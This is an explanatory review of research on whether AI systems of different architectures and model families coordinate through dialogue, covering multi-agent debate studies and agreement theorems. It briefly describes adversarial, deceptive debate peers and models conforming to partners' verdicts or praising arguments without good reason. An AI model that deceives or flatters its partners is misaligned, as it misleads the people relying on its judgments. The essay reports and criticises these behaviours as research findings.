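# Whether AI systems with different architectures can reach coordination by reasoning together in dialogue

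## What it means for different AI systems to coordinate through dialogue

AI systems coordinate through dialogue when they use messages in ordinary language to settle what to believe and what each will do. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text. A language model with a task, some tools and permission to act is called an agent. As companies put agents to work, one firm's purchasing agent will have to deal with another firm's sales agent, even though nobody designed them to work together.

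Engineers can specify in advance what messages agents can send each other, and several companies have published protocols for this. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, doubt that protocols will be enough. No protocol can cover every situation, and nobody can impose one on agents that different parties control, so agents will have to work out how to communicate as they go. It is an open question how far they can do that by giving each other reasons, and whether it matters that different developers built them.

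### Three meanings of "architecture"

Researchers use the word "architecture" for three different things, and they often report a result about one of them in words that suggest another.

An architecture, in the strict sense, is the way computations are arranged inside a model. Most large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each token (a word or a piece of one) with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Some newer designs replace most of these comparisons with recurrent layers, which take in tokens one at a time and update a memory of fixed size. This takes less computation, but the memory has to compress everything that came earlier, so designers tend to keep some attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen line in which one layer in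 every four uses full attention and the other three are recurrent. Diffusion models depart further from the usual way of generating text. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka keeps a gallery of published model designs. His *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 entries, though one developer may have many of them. Of these entries, 22 have recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. The best-known commercial models are harder to classify because their developers disclose little, but Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as transformers.

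The second meaning is model family, one developer's line of models, such as Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama or Qwen. Two families can share a network design and still differ in training data, size and much else. "Cross-architecture" usually means across model families. *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) studies Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in structured conversation. It calls them three architectures until its list of limitations, where it calls them three model families. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying "cross-architecture" to a group of Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B models, which are two generations from a single developer.

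The third meaning is a difference in post-training, the training after the main run on text, which shapes how a model answers and behaves. Two agents can have the same network and the same starting weights and differ only in post-training. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a version of Qwen3.8-27B that another company, Nous Research, trained further, so models from different developers can share a network. Post-training may matter a lot. Among the mixed groups in *Learning from Self-Debate*, copies of one base model with two kinds of post-training had the highest average accuracy after debate (56.9%), but the "cross-architecture" group gained the most from debate, 5.0 percentage points.

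The label "heterogeneous" is even looser. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lets the label cover a single model given different sets of instructions, for example one telling it to be a physicist and another telling it to be a lawyer.

### Whether anyone has mixed different designs

Most research on debate between models uses only copies of one model. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 81.5% of the studies it covers use copies of one model and 27.8% use different models (some do both). Debates that mix architectures are rarer, and the mixing seems almost accidental.

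*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) reports a three-way debate between Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and Falcon-H1-34B. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 are transformers. Falcon-H1 is not a plain transformer, and the title of its developers' paper includes the phrase "hybrid-head language models" (cited in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also tested a mixed group, made up of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. By Raschka's count, Qwen3.8-27B has recurrent layers and Inkling has none. The mixture made little visible difference to how often members switched options between the start and end of the debate. Members of the mixed group did so in 2.2% to 4.8% of cases when debating in threes, compared with 2.5% to 5.1% for three copies of Terra.

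Neither study isolates the effect of network design, because the models also differ in developer, size and training data. A clean test would need two models with different network designs but the same data and post-training. Developers do train pairs of roughly this kind. For example, the Qwen team compared its hybrid model with a full-attention baseline, and the hybrid scored higher on 8 of 9 selected benchmarks. But none of the debate studies above had such a pair talk to each other.

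Diffusion models seem more likely to provide a real difference. Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-DARM*, observe that most multi-agent systems use only autoregressive models, which write one token after another. In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) had paired a diffusion model with an autoregressive one. When the diffusion model LLaDA-8B wrote a plan and Llama-3.2-3B answered from it, the pair scored 53.5% on one set of mathematics problems. With the roles swapped, it scored 73.0%. The researchers suspect that LLaDA's clumsy prose misled Llama, which would be one way for a difference in design to hamper a conversation. But the exchange went only one way, since the model that received the plan never replied to the one that wrote it. The two networks are also similar, since LLaDA, as Raschka points out, uses the Llama 3 network without the mask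 that hides later tokens. LLaDA differs mainly in how it learned to generate text.

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) trained image-recognition networks of different designs to develop a shared non-linguistic code for picking out one image among several (*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*). A newcomer network learned the code easily. So different designs can learn to communicate, at least for a narrow purpose, but the code's signals don't include reasons that a partner could question. So far, almost all the evidence on dialogue between different AI systems is about model families.

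### Agreement and coordination

Suppose a furniture shop's agent and a courier's agent are arranging the delivery of a table. After exchanging messages, both write "Thursday at eight, back entrance". The shop's agent means the back entrance of the warehouse, but the courier's agent means the back entrance of the shop. They have agreed in the sense that both state the same plan, but the table is not delivered.

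Suppose the shop's agent and the courier's agent disagree about the high street. The shop's agent believes that roadworks have closed it, while the courier's agent insists that it is open but too slow on market days. Neither persuades the other, but both send their people to the back lane, and the delivery goes through. Coordination requires only that their actions fit together, so they have coordinated without agreeing on the reasons.

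Both cases have counterparts in experiments. Davidson and colleagues had pairs of models solve a maze by conversation. In one exchange between two copies of Grok-3, one copy gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so nothing at the outset exposed the mistake. The pair lacked grounding, which means making sure that both parties mean the same thing by a word, a coordinate or a plan.

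In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of models played games that depend on identifying what a partner is describing. People who play such games together settle on short shared names and need less effort as they go. The models succeeded without agreeing on names in this way, and their wording overlapped just as much when the researchers removed the history with a particular partner. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that two models have built up an understanding with each other.

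Agreement can still be useful. In *RoboTalk* (2026), a study of robots that work together through language, models that had guidance on communicating and had to establish a shared plan succeeded in 66% of episodes on training tasks and 72% on new ones. *RoboTalk* credits the initial plan with preventing serious mistakes.

### Kinds of dialogue

In a dialogue, what each party says can depend on what the other has said. The form that researchers have studied most is multi-agent debate, in which models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise them over several rounds. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* gives the rule for copies of one model. Write $M$ for the model, $q$ for the question, $I_j$ for the instruction to agent $j$ and $A_t$ for the set of all answers in round $t$. Each agent first answers alone, and from the second round on it also reads what everyone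 answered in the round before:

$$a_j^{(1)} = M(I_j, q), \qquad a_j^{(t)} = M(I_j, q, A_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t \ge 2.$$

When the models differ, each agent has its own $M$. A vote uses only the first equation. Debate adds the second, so dialogue can contribute only through $A_{t-1}$.

Cox has a more demanding standard for dialogue. He contrasts monological reasoning, in which premises and definitions are fixed from the start, with dialogical reasoning, in which the parties revise their claims and the meaning of their terms in response to each other. By that standard, a debate over a multiple-choice question is a limited form of dialogue, because the parties cannot change the options.

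Dialogues also differ in purpose. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) distinguish inquiry from persuasion in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. In an inquiry, the parties try to find out what is true or what they should do. One may supply a premise and the other the step that completes the argument, and either may attack its own arguments. Ideally, the dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the parties' combined beliefs, under rules of inference that let new information overturn an earlier conclusion. This assumes that the parties are honest and share everything relevant. In persuasion, the parties compete. Each builds its own case and, in the standard formal models, cannot attack it. Negotiation differs from both because the parties have to divide something or trade. Davidson and colleagues note that negotiators can often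 gain by withholding information and deceiving.

The shop's agent and the courier's agent could go through all three in one call. They work out whether the lane is wide enough for the van, the courier's agent tries to persuade the shop's agent that Friday is safer, and then they negotiate the fee.

### Four situations

How much dialogue can achieve depends on what stands between the parties and a good joint action.

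AI systems may share a goal but hold different pieces of the information, as in the maze experiment. Each model receives a six-by-six grid with about half the cells hidden. The two views together make up the whole map, and a move counts only if both models agree to it. Neither model gains by lying, but coordination can still fail if one leaves something out or misreads the other.

In other cases, the parties know enough, but several joint plans are equally good. Thursday and Friday both suit the shop and the courier, as long as they choose the same day. A single message ("Thursday") can settle it, because once each expects the other on Thursday, neither has a reason to come on Friday. The reasons for choosing a day hardly matter, so a coin toss that both can see would work just as well.

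Conflicting interests make messages less credible. If the shop pays more for urgent deliveries, its agent has a motive to deny that the table is urgent, and the courier's agent has a motive to doubt the denial. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one.

Finally, one participant may be deceptive. Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may say or do anything, including lie. This goes beyond an open conflict of interest because the deceiver can pose as a partner that shares the goal. In one series of debates in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), two copies of GPT-4.1 debate hard mathematics problems with a third copy, then with an honest GPT-oss-120b in its place, and then with an adversarial GPT-oss-120b.

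A result from one of these situations does not carry over to another. For example, if two models solve every maze together, that does not show how they would bargain with each other.

### Three comparisons

When models with different architectures talk and then do well on a task, the dialogue may have contributed little to the result. Three comparisons help show how much it contributed.

One comparison is with the best single model working alone. The best model is a better baseline than the average of the two, because a strong model paired with a weak one can easily beat that average. In the diffusion experiment by Berrayana and colleagues, the better order of roles reached 73.0%, but LLaDA alone scored 80.0% on the same problems.

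The group must also beat a vote without dialogue, in which the same models answer separately and the most common answer wins. Several attempts are better than one even when no model sees another's answer, so the vote needs as many attempts as the debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares each debate with a control without dialogue that uses the same models and generates the same number of answers per problem. One version of the control also uses the debate's randomness settings.

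Another baseline is debate among copies of one model. If the copies gain as much as the mixed group, the gain comes from debate rather than from differences between the models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), groups of different small models only occasionally beat the best group of copies. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate between copies narrowed the range of ideas across sessions, compared with voting. Five models from five developers showed the same narrowing, which suggests that the sameness of the copies was not the cause.

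Few studies make all three comparisons. *PACE* (2026) re-examines Heter-MAD, a debate method that sends each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. The mixture beat the average of its two single-model versions under all four debate procedures. It beat the better of the two under three procedures and lost to it under one. The original results include no vote over repeated samples and no figures for compute use, so they don't show whether talking helped. Cox leaves conversations between copies of one model to future work.

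### Four positions

Researchers take roughly four views of coordination through dialogue, though they do not always have the same situation in mind. Some think dialogue changes what participants believe, so much that they reach ideas none of them started with. Others, drawing on the mathematics of rational belief, argue that parties who honestly exchange their beliefs pool their information and so come to agree. A third group attributes most of the gains from debate to the number of answers and thinks discussion adds little to a vote. Game theorists argue that talk alone cannot bind parties whose interests differ.

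## The case that dialogue changes what the participants hold

Cox, who teaches philosophy and ethics at the College of the Atlantic in Maine, thinks a good conversation can leave both parties with beliefs that neither brought to it and a different understanding of their own words. He takes this view from peace studies, the study of how people end conflicts, and wants AI systems to reason in the same way. According to College of the Atlantic's *Book suggests new vision for artificial intelligience*, his earlier book on the subject also draws on Quaker, Gandhian and Indigenous traditions of reasoning together.

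### The idea and its sources

The philosopher Martin Buber distinguished I-It relations, in which one person treats another as an object to study or use, from I-Thou relations, in which the two meet as subjects. Roger Fisher and William Ury, writing about negotiation, separated positions (what people say they want) from interests (why they want it). If the shop's agent insists on Thursday and the courier's agent on Friday, their positions conflict. But the shop may only want the table gone before the weekend, and the courier may only want to avoid Thursday's market traffic, so a Thursday delivery before the market opens would suit both. John Paul Lederach, who writes on peacebuilding, argued that the parties to a dispute should change the relationship that produced it as well as settle the dispute.

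Cox uses these ideas to contrast monological and dialogical reasoning. A monological reasoner treats other people's views as data, and succeeds by winning the argument or finding the best compromise. In dialogical reasoning, the parties instead look for an understanding that neither had before, though some disagreements may remain.

Cox's standard for successful dialogue is hard to fail. His summary of dialogical reasoning lists "genuine agreement" as part of success, but he later writes that dialogue does not require the parties to converge. Agreement can then count as success because the parties transformed each other, and so can disagreement because they were honest. Anyone testing the idea has to state in advance which outcomes would count against it.

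### New conclusions and new meanings

A modest version of the claim has a proof. Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, designed conversations in which two agents build an argument that neither could build alone. Each agent $i$ has a finite set of beliefs $\Sigma_i$, consisting of facts and if-then rules. An argument is a pair $\langle \Phi, \varphi \rangle$, where $\Phi$ is a consistent set of beliefs from which the claim $\varphi$ follows, with nothing in it that the derivation does not need. Suppose the shop's agent believes that the table is unwrapped ($u$), and the courier's agent believes that unwrapped furniture needs a closed van ($u \rightarrow c$). Then the argument

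$$\langle \{u,\; u \rightarrow c\},\; c \rangle$$

is available from $\Sigma_1 \cup \Sigma_2$ but from neither set alone.

Once the agents have built the argument, they can test it by collecting counterarguments in a tree, where each argument sits below the one it opposes. The courier's agent might object that an open van will do on a dry day. Each belief has a number for how much weight its source deserves, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest belief. Black and Hunter prove that these dialogues always reach the same result as a single reasoner with both agents' beliefs. The agents share only beliefs that could bear on the question, because Black and Hunter had medicine in mind, where privacy often rules out pooling everything. According to *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), no earlier inquiry system combined this kind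 of joint search with a dialogue that explains the agents' reasoning.

In the proof, dialogue can only produce a conclusion that was already implicit in the agents' combined beliefs, even if that conclusion is new to each of them. The symbols also keep the same meaning throughout. Cox makes the stronger claim that the parties can change their terms and premises as they talk.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues invent a conversation in which dialogue changes what a participant believes. A woman argues against abortion on the ground that all humans have a right to life. An AI system asks her about the death penalty, which she supports, and points out the contradiction. She then narrows her principle to all humans except those who have taken a life. She now holds a different premise, though nobody gave her a missing fact. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want formal dialogues to allow such moves,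 and note that researchers have yet to formalise the change of belief that follows.

### Cox's experiment

Cox tested his idea on his own proposal, Viral Collaborative Wisdom (VCW), which approaches AI alignment by building relationships with AI systems rather than controlling them. One model, the Proposer, defended VCW, and another, the Responder, criticised it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o rotated through both roles, making six conditions. Each pair exchanged 12 messages over six turns, 72 in all. Every participant received a 4,963-word background document and new instructions for the opening, middle and synthesis stages. Claude also served throughout as Monitor, rating each exchange, and as Translator, summarising it in plain language.

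The models raised different objections. Claude's recurring question was how anyone could tell a system that had developed moral roots from one that had learned to simulate them. Cox concludes that different models make complementary critics, but his abstract attributes concerns about scale to Gemini and concerns about bias to GPT-4o, while the passages he quotes show the reverse. Each model was the Responder in only two conversations and was never paired with a copy of itself. Even if the differences are real, they don't show that dialogue changed anything, since each model could have raised its objections without a dialogue.

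Cox's evidence that the dialogue deepened is mostly the length of the messages. They averaged 6,628 characters in the first two turns and 9,414 in the middle three, a rise of 42%. But for the middle turns, Cox had instructed the Proposer to dig deeper into mechanisms and the Responder to press harder, and models following those instructions would have written more anyway. Cox finds the new ideas in the last turn, where the average fell to 6,516, the lowest of the three, which conflicts with using length as a measure of depth.

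Cox's best evidence is Claude's suggestion, in the last turn, that VCW might be a "transitional framework", useful for current and near-term AI even if it could not handle superintelligence. Neither model had started with that view. GPT-4o had defended VCW as a comprehensive solution, and Claude had attacked it as fundamentally flawed. However, for that turn Cox had instructed the Proposer to explore common ground and the Responder to assess where agreements had emerged. "Useful for now" is an obvious halfway point between the two starting positions, and Cox says that dialogue does not aim at splitting differences. He also reports that Responders converged on this view despite starting from different objections. That makes it less likely that the idea came from one particular exchange, and more likely that these models would offer it to anyone who asked for middle ground.

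Cox also reports no evidence of premature convergence, and quotes Claude's continued scepticism in another conversation. But when Claude defended VCW to Gemini, Gemini ended by praising the defence lavishly and writing, "I am now convinced that VCW represents a significant advance". Cox counts this as transformation. Perhaps it was, but an agreeable model would have written the same thing without a good argument. Cox had sensibly told Responders not to sacrifice honesty for the appearance of consensus, but we can't tell from that instruction whether they complied.

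The judge was not independent either, because Claude monitored all six conversations and took part in four of them. To check the Monitor, Cox had three instances of Claude assess the same excerpt, and all three identified the same dynamic. This shows that Claude is consistent, but three copies can share a bias. Claude also built the software, analysed the transcripts, chose representative quotations and wrote first drafts of parts of the paper. Cox discloses all of this and presents the collaboration as a small piece of evidence for his view. He had no human experts rate the dialogues.

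In pilot conversations, Cox found by accident that the models kept getting the name of the proposal wrong, writing "Cooperative" 90 times and the correct "Collaborative" only 3 times. When he added a note about the correct name to every prompt, the counts reversed exactly. He takes the episode as support for his claim that shared meaning needs constant effort in dialogue, and calls his correction a dialogical intervention. But Cox, not the models, corrected the mistake, and he did so by fixing the term in advance, which is how he describes monological reasoning. The result is discouraging for coordination, because the models largely agreed on the wrong name.

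Cox acknowledges that he used only three model families, all from Western companies, and tested one proposal over six turns. He also noticed that the dialogues contained little about VCW's claims that AI systems have interests of their own, and he can't tell whether his prompts or the models' training caused this. He says he is contributing a method for criticising proposals and has not validated VCW. Some critics think language models cannot have real dialogue at all, and Cox replies that this should be tested by experiment. That seems right, but his own experiment was unlikely to produce evidence against his view.

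### Verdicts and values in moral debates

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, measured changes of mind on a much larger scale. They took the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these dilemmas in pairs. The possible verdicts were that the writer, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed. In the synchronous format, both models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, until they agreed or had completed four rounds.

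| Pair | Same verdict in round one | Share of dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Claude and Gemini were the only pair in which both models changed position about equally often. When either debated GPT, one model made almost all the changes, so those debates are hard to describe as mutual transformation.

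The researchers also looked at the values behind the verdicts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values that two explanations invoke, their similarity is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}.$$

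Similarity rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. The labels are noisy (a human's labels for 100 explanations had a similarity of 0.53 with Gemini's), but random noise would not produce this difference.

This is better evidence than Cox's that more than the verdict changes, but it does not show that the values changed first. A model that switches to "not to blame" has to give reasons for its new verdict, and its partner has just supplied suitable values. Those values may have caused the switch, or the model may have switched for some other reason and then used them to justify it.

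The effect of speaking order suggests that some of the switching had little to do with reasons. In the round-robin format, models answered in turn, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts before giving their own. Claude and GPT agreed within one round in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, but in about 40% when GPT did, which is less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

To separate stubbornness from conformity (changing an answer because others hold a different one, without a good reason), Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model. For model $m$, dilemma $d$ and round $r$, the score for verdict $v$ is

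$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n^{\text{prev}}_{vd,r} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n^{\text{within}}_{vd,r}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general leaning towards that verdict and $\phi$ is the effect of the particular dilemma. The term with $\alpha$ applies only if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round, so $\alpha$ measures inertia. The two $n$ terms count how many times the verdict has appeared in earlier rounds and in the current one, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model follows the corresponding count.

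GPT had the most inertia. Its previous verdict multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict again by 8.27. It was also the most responsive to verdicts given earlier in the same round, each of which multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 8.68, compared with 5.21 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. So GPT tended to follow other models' verdicts before it had given its own, and to keep its own verdict afterward. If a model were only weighing reasons, its verdict should not depend so much on whether it heard them before or after its own first answer.

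Telling the models to give some weight to reaching consensus also made GPT change its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Cox's closing request for common ground could have had a similar effect.

### Telling deliberation from imitation

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, try to tell from the course of a debate whether its participants deliberated or merely fell into line. They had models play city-planning stakeholders and political figures. In each round, agent $a$ gives a stance $x_a^t$ from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a judging model scores how well the message justifies the stance, with $q_a^t$ between 0 and 1. For $A$ agents and $T$ rounds, engagement is the average movement, weighted by the quality of the reasoning:

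$$\text{Engagement} = \frac{1}{A(T-1)} \sum_{a=1}^{A} \sum_{t=2}^{T} q_a^t \,\lvert x_a^t - x_a^{t-1} \rvert.$$

A small, well-argued concession can add more to the sum than a sudden capitulation. An agent that moves one step for good reasons ($q = 0.9$) adds 0.9, while an agent that jumps from −2 to 1 with hardly any justification ($q = 0.2$) adds 0.6.

Three other measures cover responsiveness (whether agents move towards what the others said earlier), influence (whether everyone moves towards the same agent) and balance (whether disagreement narrows gradually or collapses in one round). To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues deliberately spoiled debates. Telling one agent to dominate lowered the score for evenly shared influence by 83%, and forcing early agreement lowered balance by 76%. Agreement without evidence had its largest effect on engagement, which fell by 64%.

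Pitre and colleagues also asked people to choose the better deliberation from pairs of transcripts. People preferred the longer debate in only 48% to 53% of comparisons, which is about chance. Whether a debate reached consensus predicted their choices little better, at 51% to 57%. The average of the four process measures matched their choices in 70% to 75% of comparisons, but part of that match comes from the instructions, which told raters to look for engagement, responsiveness and fair influence. The result for length still weakens the evidence from Cox's 42%, although he measured single messages and Pitre and colleagues measured whole debates.

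The measures were also somewhat related to accuracy. When most agents started with the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, debates with high process scores reached the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. These cases come from a sample of only 100 questions.

The responsiveness measure can still reward imitation. It favours well-justified moves towards the group, so a model that conforms and then writes a fluent explanation will score well unless the judging model detects the imitation.

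Pitre and colleagues also compared mixed groups with copies of one model, which Cox did not do. In the political debates, engagement was 0.24 for mixed groups and 0.23 for copies, and responsiveness was 0.15 and 0.14. Balance differed more, at 0.20 and 0.12. Mixing models seems to have slowed the collapse into agreement without making participants much more willing to change their positions. Copies had more stable outcomes and higher satisfaction with them, but perhaps only because they had less to disagree about.

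### Controls that would decide the matter

Repeating Cox's conversations with copies of one model in both roles would show whether the results depend on mixing model families. One model should also write about VCW alone, at the same length and with the same closing instructions. If it also proposes a transitional framework, the idea doesn't require dialogue. Some runs should leave out the request for common ground, and human experts who don't know which models took part should rate the transcripts.

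To find out whether reasons cause the changes, researchers could keep the partner's verdict the same and pair it with a sound argument, a flawed argument, or no argument. A model that switches equally often in all three cases is conforming. Another group of models should answer again without seeing any partner's verdict, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

A conversation does not alter a language model's weights, so any change in what the model holds lasts only while it has the transcript, unless someone later uses the transcript for training, as Cox suggests. While the model still has the transcript, researchers could test how far the change extends by giving the model a dilemma the two parties never discussed. If Claude has adopted GPT's concern for personal boundaries, it should apply that concern to the new case, even where it counts against the person Claude would otherwise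 side with.

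## The case that honest exchange of beliefs leads to agreement

Cox allows for honest parties who talk at length and still disagree. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that this cannot happen if the parties reason perfectly and start from the same assumptions. Later researchers worked out how long such parties need to talk and whether the shared view they reach is a good one. The parties in these proofs mostly exchange probabilities rather than arguments. Mathematicians usually call them Alice and Bob, so here Alice is the shop's agent and Bob is the courier's.

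### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considers two people with a common prior, meaning that before learning anything they give the same probability to every way the world might be. They then learn different things, and each updates by Bayes' rule, discarding the possibilities that the new information excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The probability each then gives to an event is their posterior. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Aumann proves that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal.

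The proof is short. Alice's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups that she cannot tell apart, and Bob's information does the same for him. Let $\pi$ be the common prior, $A$ the event, and $M$ the smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the true one. $M$ consists of whole groups of Alice's. Her posterior $p$ is common knowledge, so she would give $A$ the probability $p$ in every one of those groups, and the average over $M$ must be $p$ too. $M$ also consists of whole groups of Bob's, so the same average must equal his posterior $q$:

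$$p = \pi(A \mid M) = q.$$

Neither of them needs to know the other's evidence. Alice may have read the traffic reports while Bob has spoken to the driver. But Alice and Bob do not meet the common knowledge condition just by telling each other their posteriors, because hearing Bob's gives Alice new information that may change her posterior.

### Reaching agreement by taking turns

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how Alice and Bob can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. Alice states hers, Bob updates on it and states his, Alice updates on that, and so on. Each statement rules out the possibilities in which the speaker would have given a different number. If each could have learned only finitely many things, the updating eventually stops, and at that point they state the same probability.

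This example, simplified from *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), shows the steps. Alice and Bob want to know whether a table will arrive late. Both have records of 68 past deliveries and think this one is equally likely to resemble any of them. Alice knows the size of the table, and Bob knows which driver is on duty.

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
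| Large table | 9 late, 3 on time | none | 24 on time |
| Small table | 24 on time | 8 late | none |

The table is large, and driver 1 is on duty. Large tables were late 9 of 36 times, so Alice says 1/4. She would have said the same for a small table (8 of 32), so Bob learns nothing from her answer. Driver 1 was late 9 of 36 times, so Bob also says 1/4.

They have now stated the same number, but they have not finished. Bob would have said 1 for driver 2 and 0 for driver 3, so Alice can work out that driver 1 is on duty. Large tables with driver 1 were late 9 times in 12, so she changes her answer to 3/4. She would have said 0 for a small table, so Bob now knows that the table is large, and he says 3/4 too. If they had stopped when their answers first matched, as the models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's moral debates did, they would have settled on 1/4.

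Rational parties can also look stubborn. For any number $n$, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a conversation in which two parties repeat their conflicting probabilities unchanged for $n-1$ steps and then suddenly agree. Their later paper shows that any finite sequence of stated probabilities, however odd, could be a conversation between two perfect reasoners with some prior and some private information, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of complete certainty.

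So a researcher cannot tell from a list of stated beliefs alone that the parties reasoned badly. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof allows any prior and evidence that would produce those beliefs, and a researcher who knows what each party saw can rule out most of these combinations.

### How much they have to say

If Alice and Bob had to exchange everything they knew, it would be no surprise that they agreed. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began by conjecturing that agreement might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. He proved the opposite. Suppose it is enough for the two to come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, taking turns, they need at most

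$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000. The bound stays the same however much they know.

The proof keeps track of the average square of the stated probabilities. Let $a$ be the probability Alice has just stated and $b$ Bob's reply. Bob has taken $a$ into account, and it follows that, averaging over the prior,

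$$E[b^2] - E[a^2] = E[(b-a)^2].$$

If the two numbers still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$, so each message raises the average square by more than that. The average square of a probability can't exceed 1, so disagreement this large can last for at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

The messages can be crude. Alice only needs to say whether her estimate is higher than, lower than or close to that of an imagined bystander who knows only what was said in the conversation. With these two-bit messages, the bound grows only by a constant factor, though the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072. Taking turns is not always the quickest method. In one of his examples, it takes nearly $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, while two short messages with deliberately added noise would be enough.

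Computing the beliefs to exchange is harder than exchanging them. A perfect Bayesian has to keep a probability for every possible state of the world, and 10,000 bits of relevant facts allow $2^{10,000}$ states. Aaronson gives a procedure that limited agents could use to imitate perfect Bayesians, and its running time does not depend on the number of facts. But the running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which he acknowledges is not practical.

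### Agreement that pools nothing

Aaronson also notes that two agents who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. Honest, perfect reasoners can also agree without learning anything from each other. Suppose Alice sees the result of one fair coin toss, Bob sees the result of another, and they are asked for the probability that the results differ. Whatever Alice has seen, Bob's coin is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Each could predict the other's answer, so hearing it teaches them nothing, even though their two results together determine whether the tosses differ.

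If Alice could say "mine was heads", Bob would know the answer immediately. Here, giving a reason achieves what no exchange of probabilities can, which is an argument for dialogue in ordinary language. The theorems matter more when the evidence is too long to send or the partner could not understand it.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis point out that such cases are rare. For almost any prior, exchanging probabilities leads in one step to the answer that the parties would have reached by pooling their information. Suppose Bob's coin lands tails with probability 0.51. Alice then gives the results a probability of 0.51 of differing if she has seen heads and 0.49 if she has seen tails, so Bob can infer her result from her number. But this works only if both know about the slight bias and Alice states her probability accurately to two decimal places. A language model whose stated probabilities vary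 by a few percentage points between attempts would hide the signal completely, so the rarity of these cases is little comfort in practice.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), explain when agreement can be trusted. They call the two coin tosses informational complements, because each is useless alone but useful with the other. Pieces of information are substitutes if learning one is less useful to someone who already has the other, as with two weather forecasts for the same day. Under a suitable version of the substitutes condition, parties who agree closely enough are also close to what they would believe if they pooled all their information.

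Agreeing "closely enough" can be demanding. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Alice and Bob will be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if they run Aaronson's two-bit protocol with its tolerance set to $\varepsilon^3/1000$, which is one in a million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The substitutes condition may also exclude the conversations that people most want to have. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies parties who try to agree on the best action, and shows that similar earlier conditions hold only when a fixed, limited amount of communication would solve the problem. For other problems, the value that agreement guarantees falls exponentially as the necessary communication grows, so agreement is the weakest sign of success when Alice and Bob have the most to tell each other.

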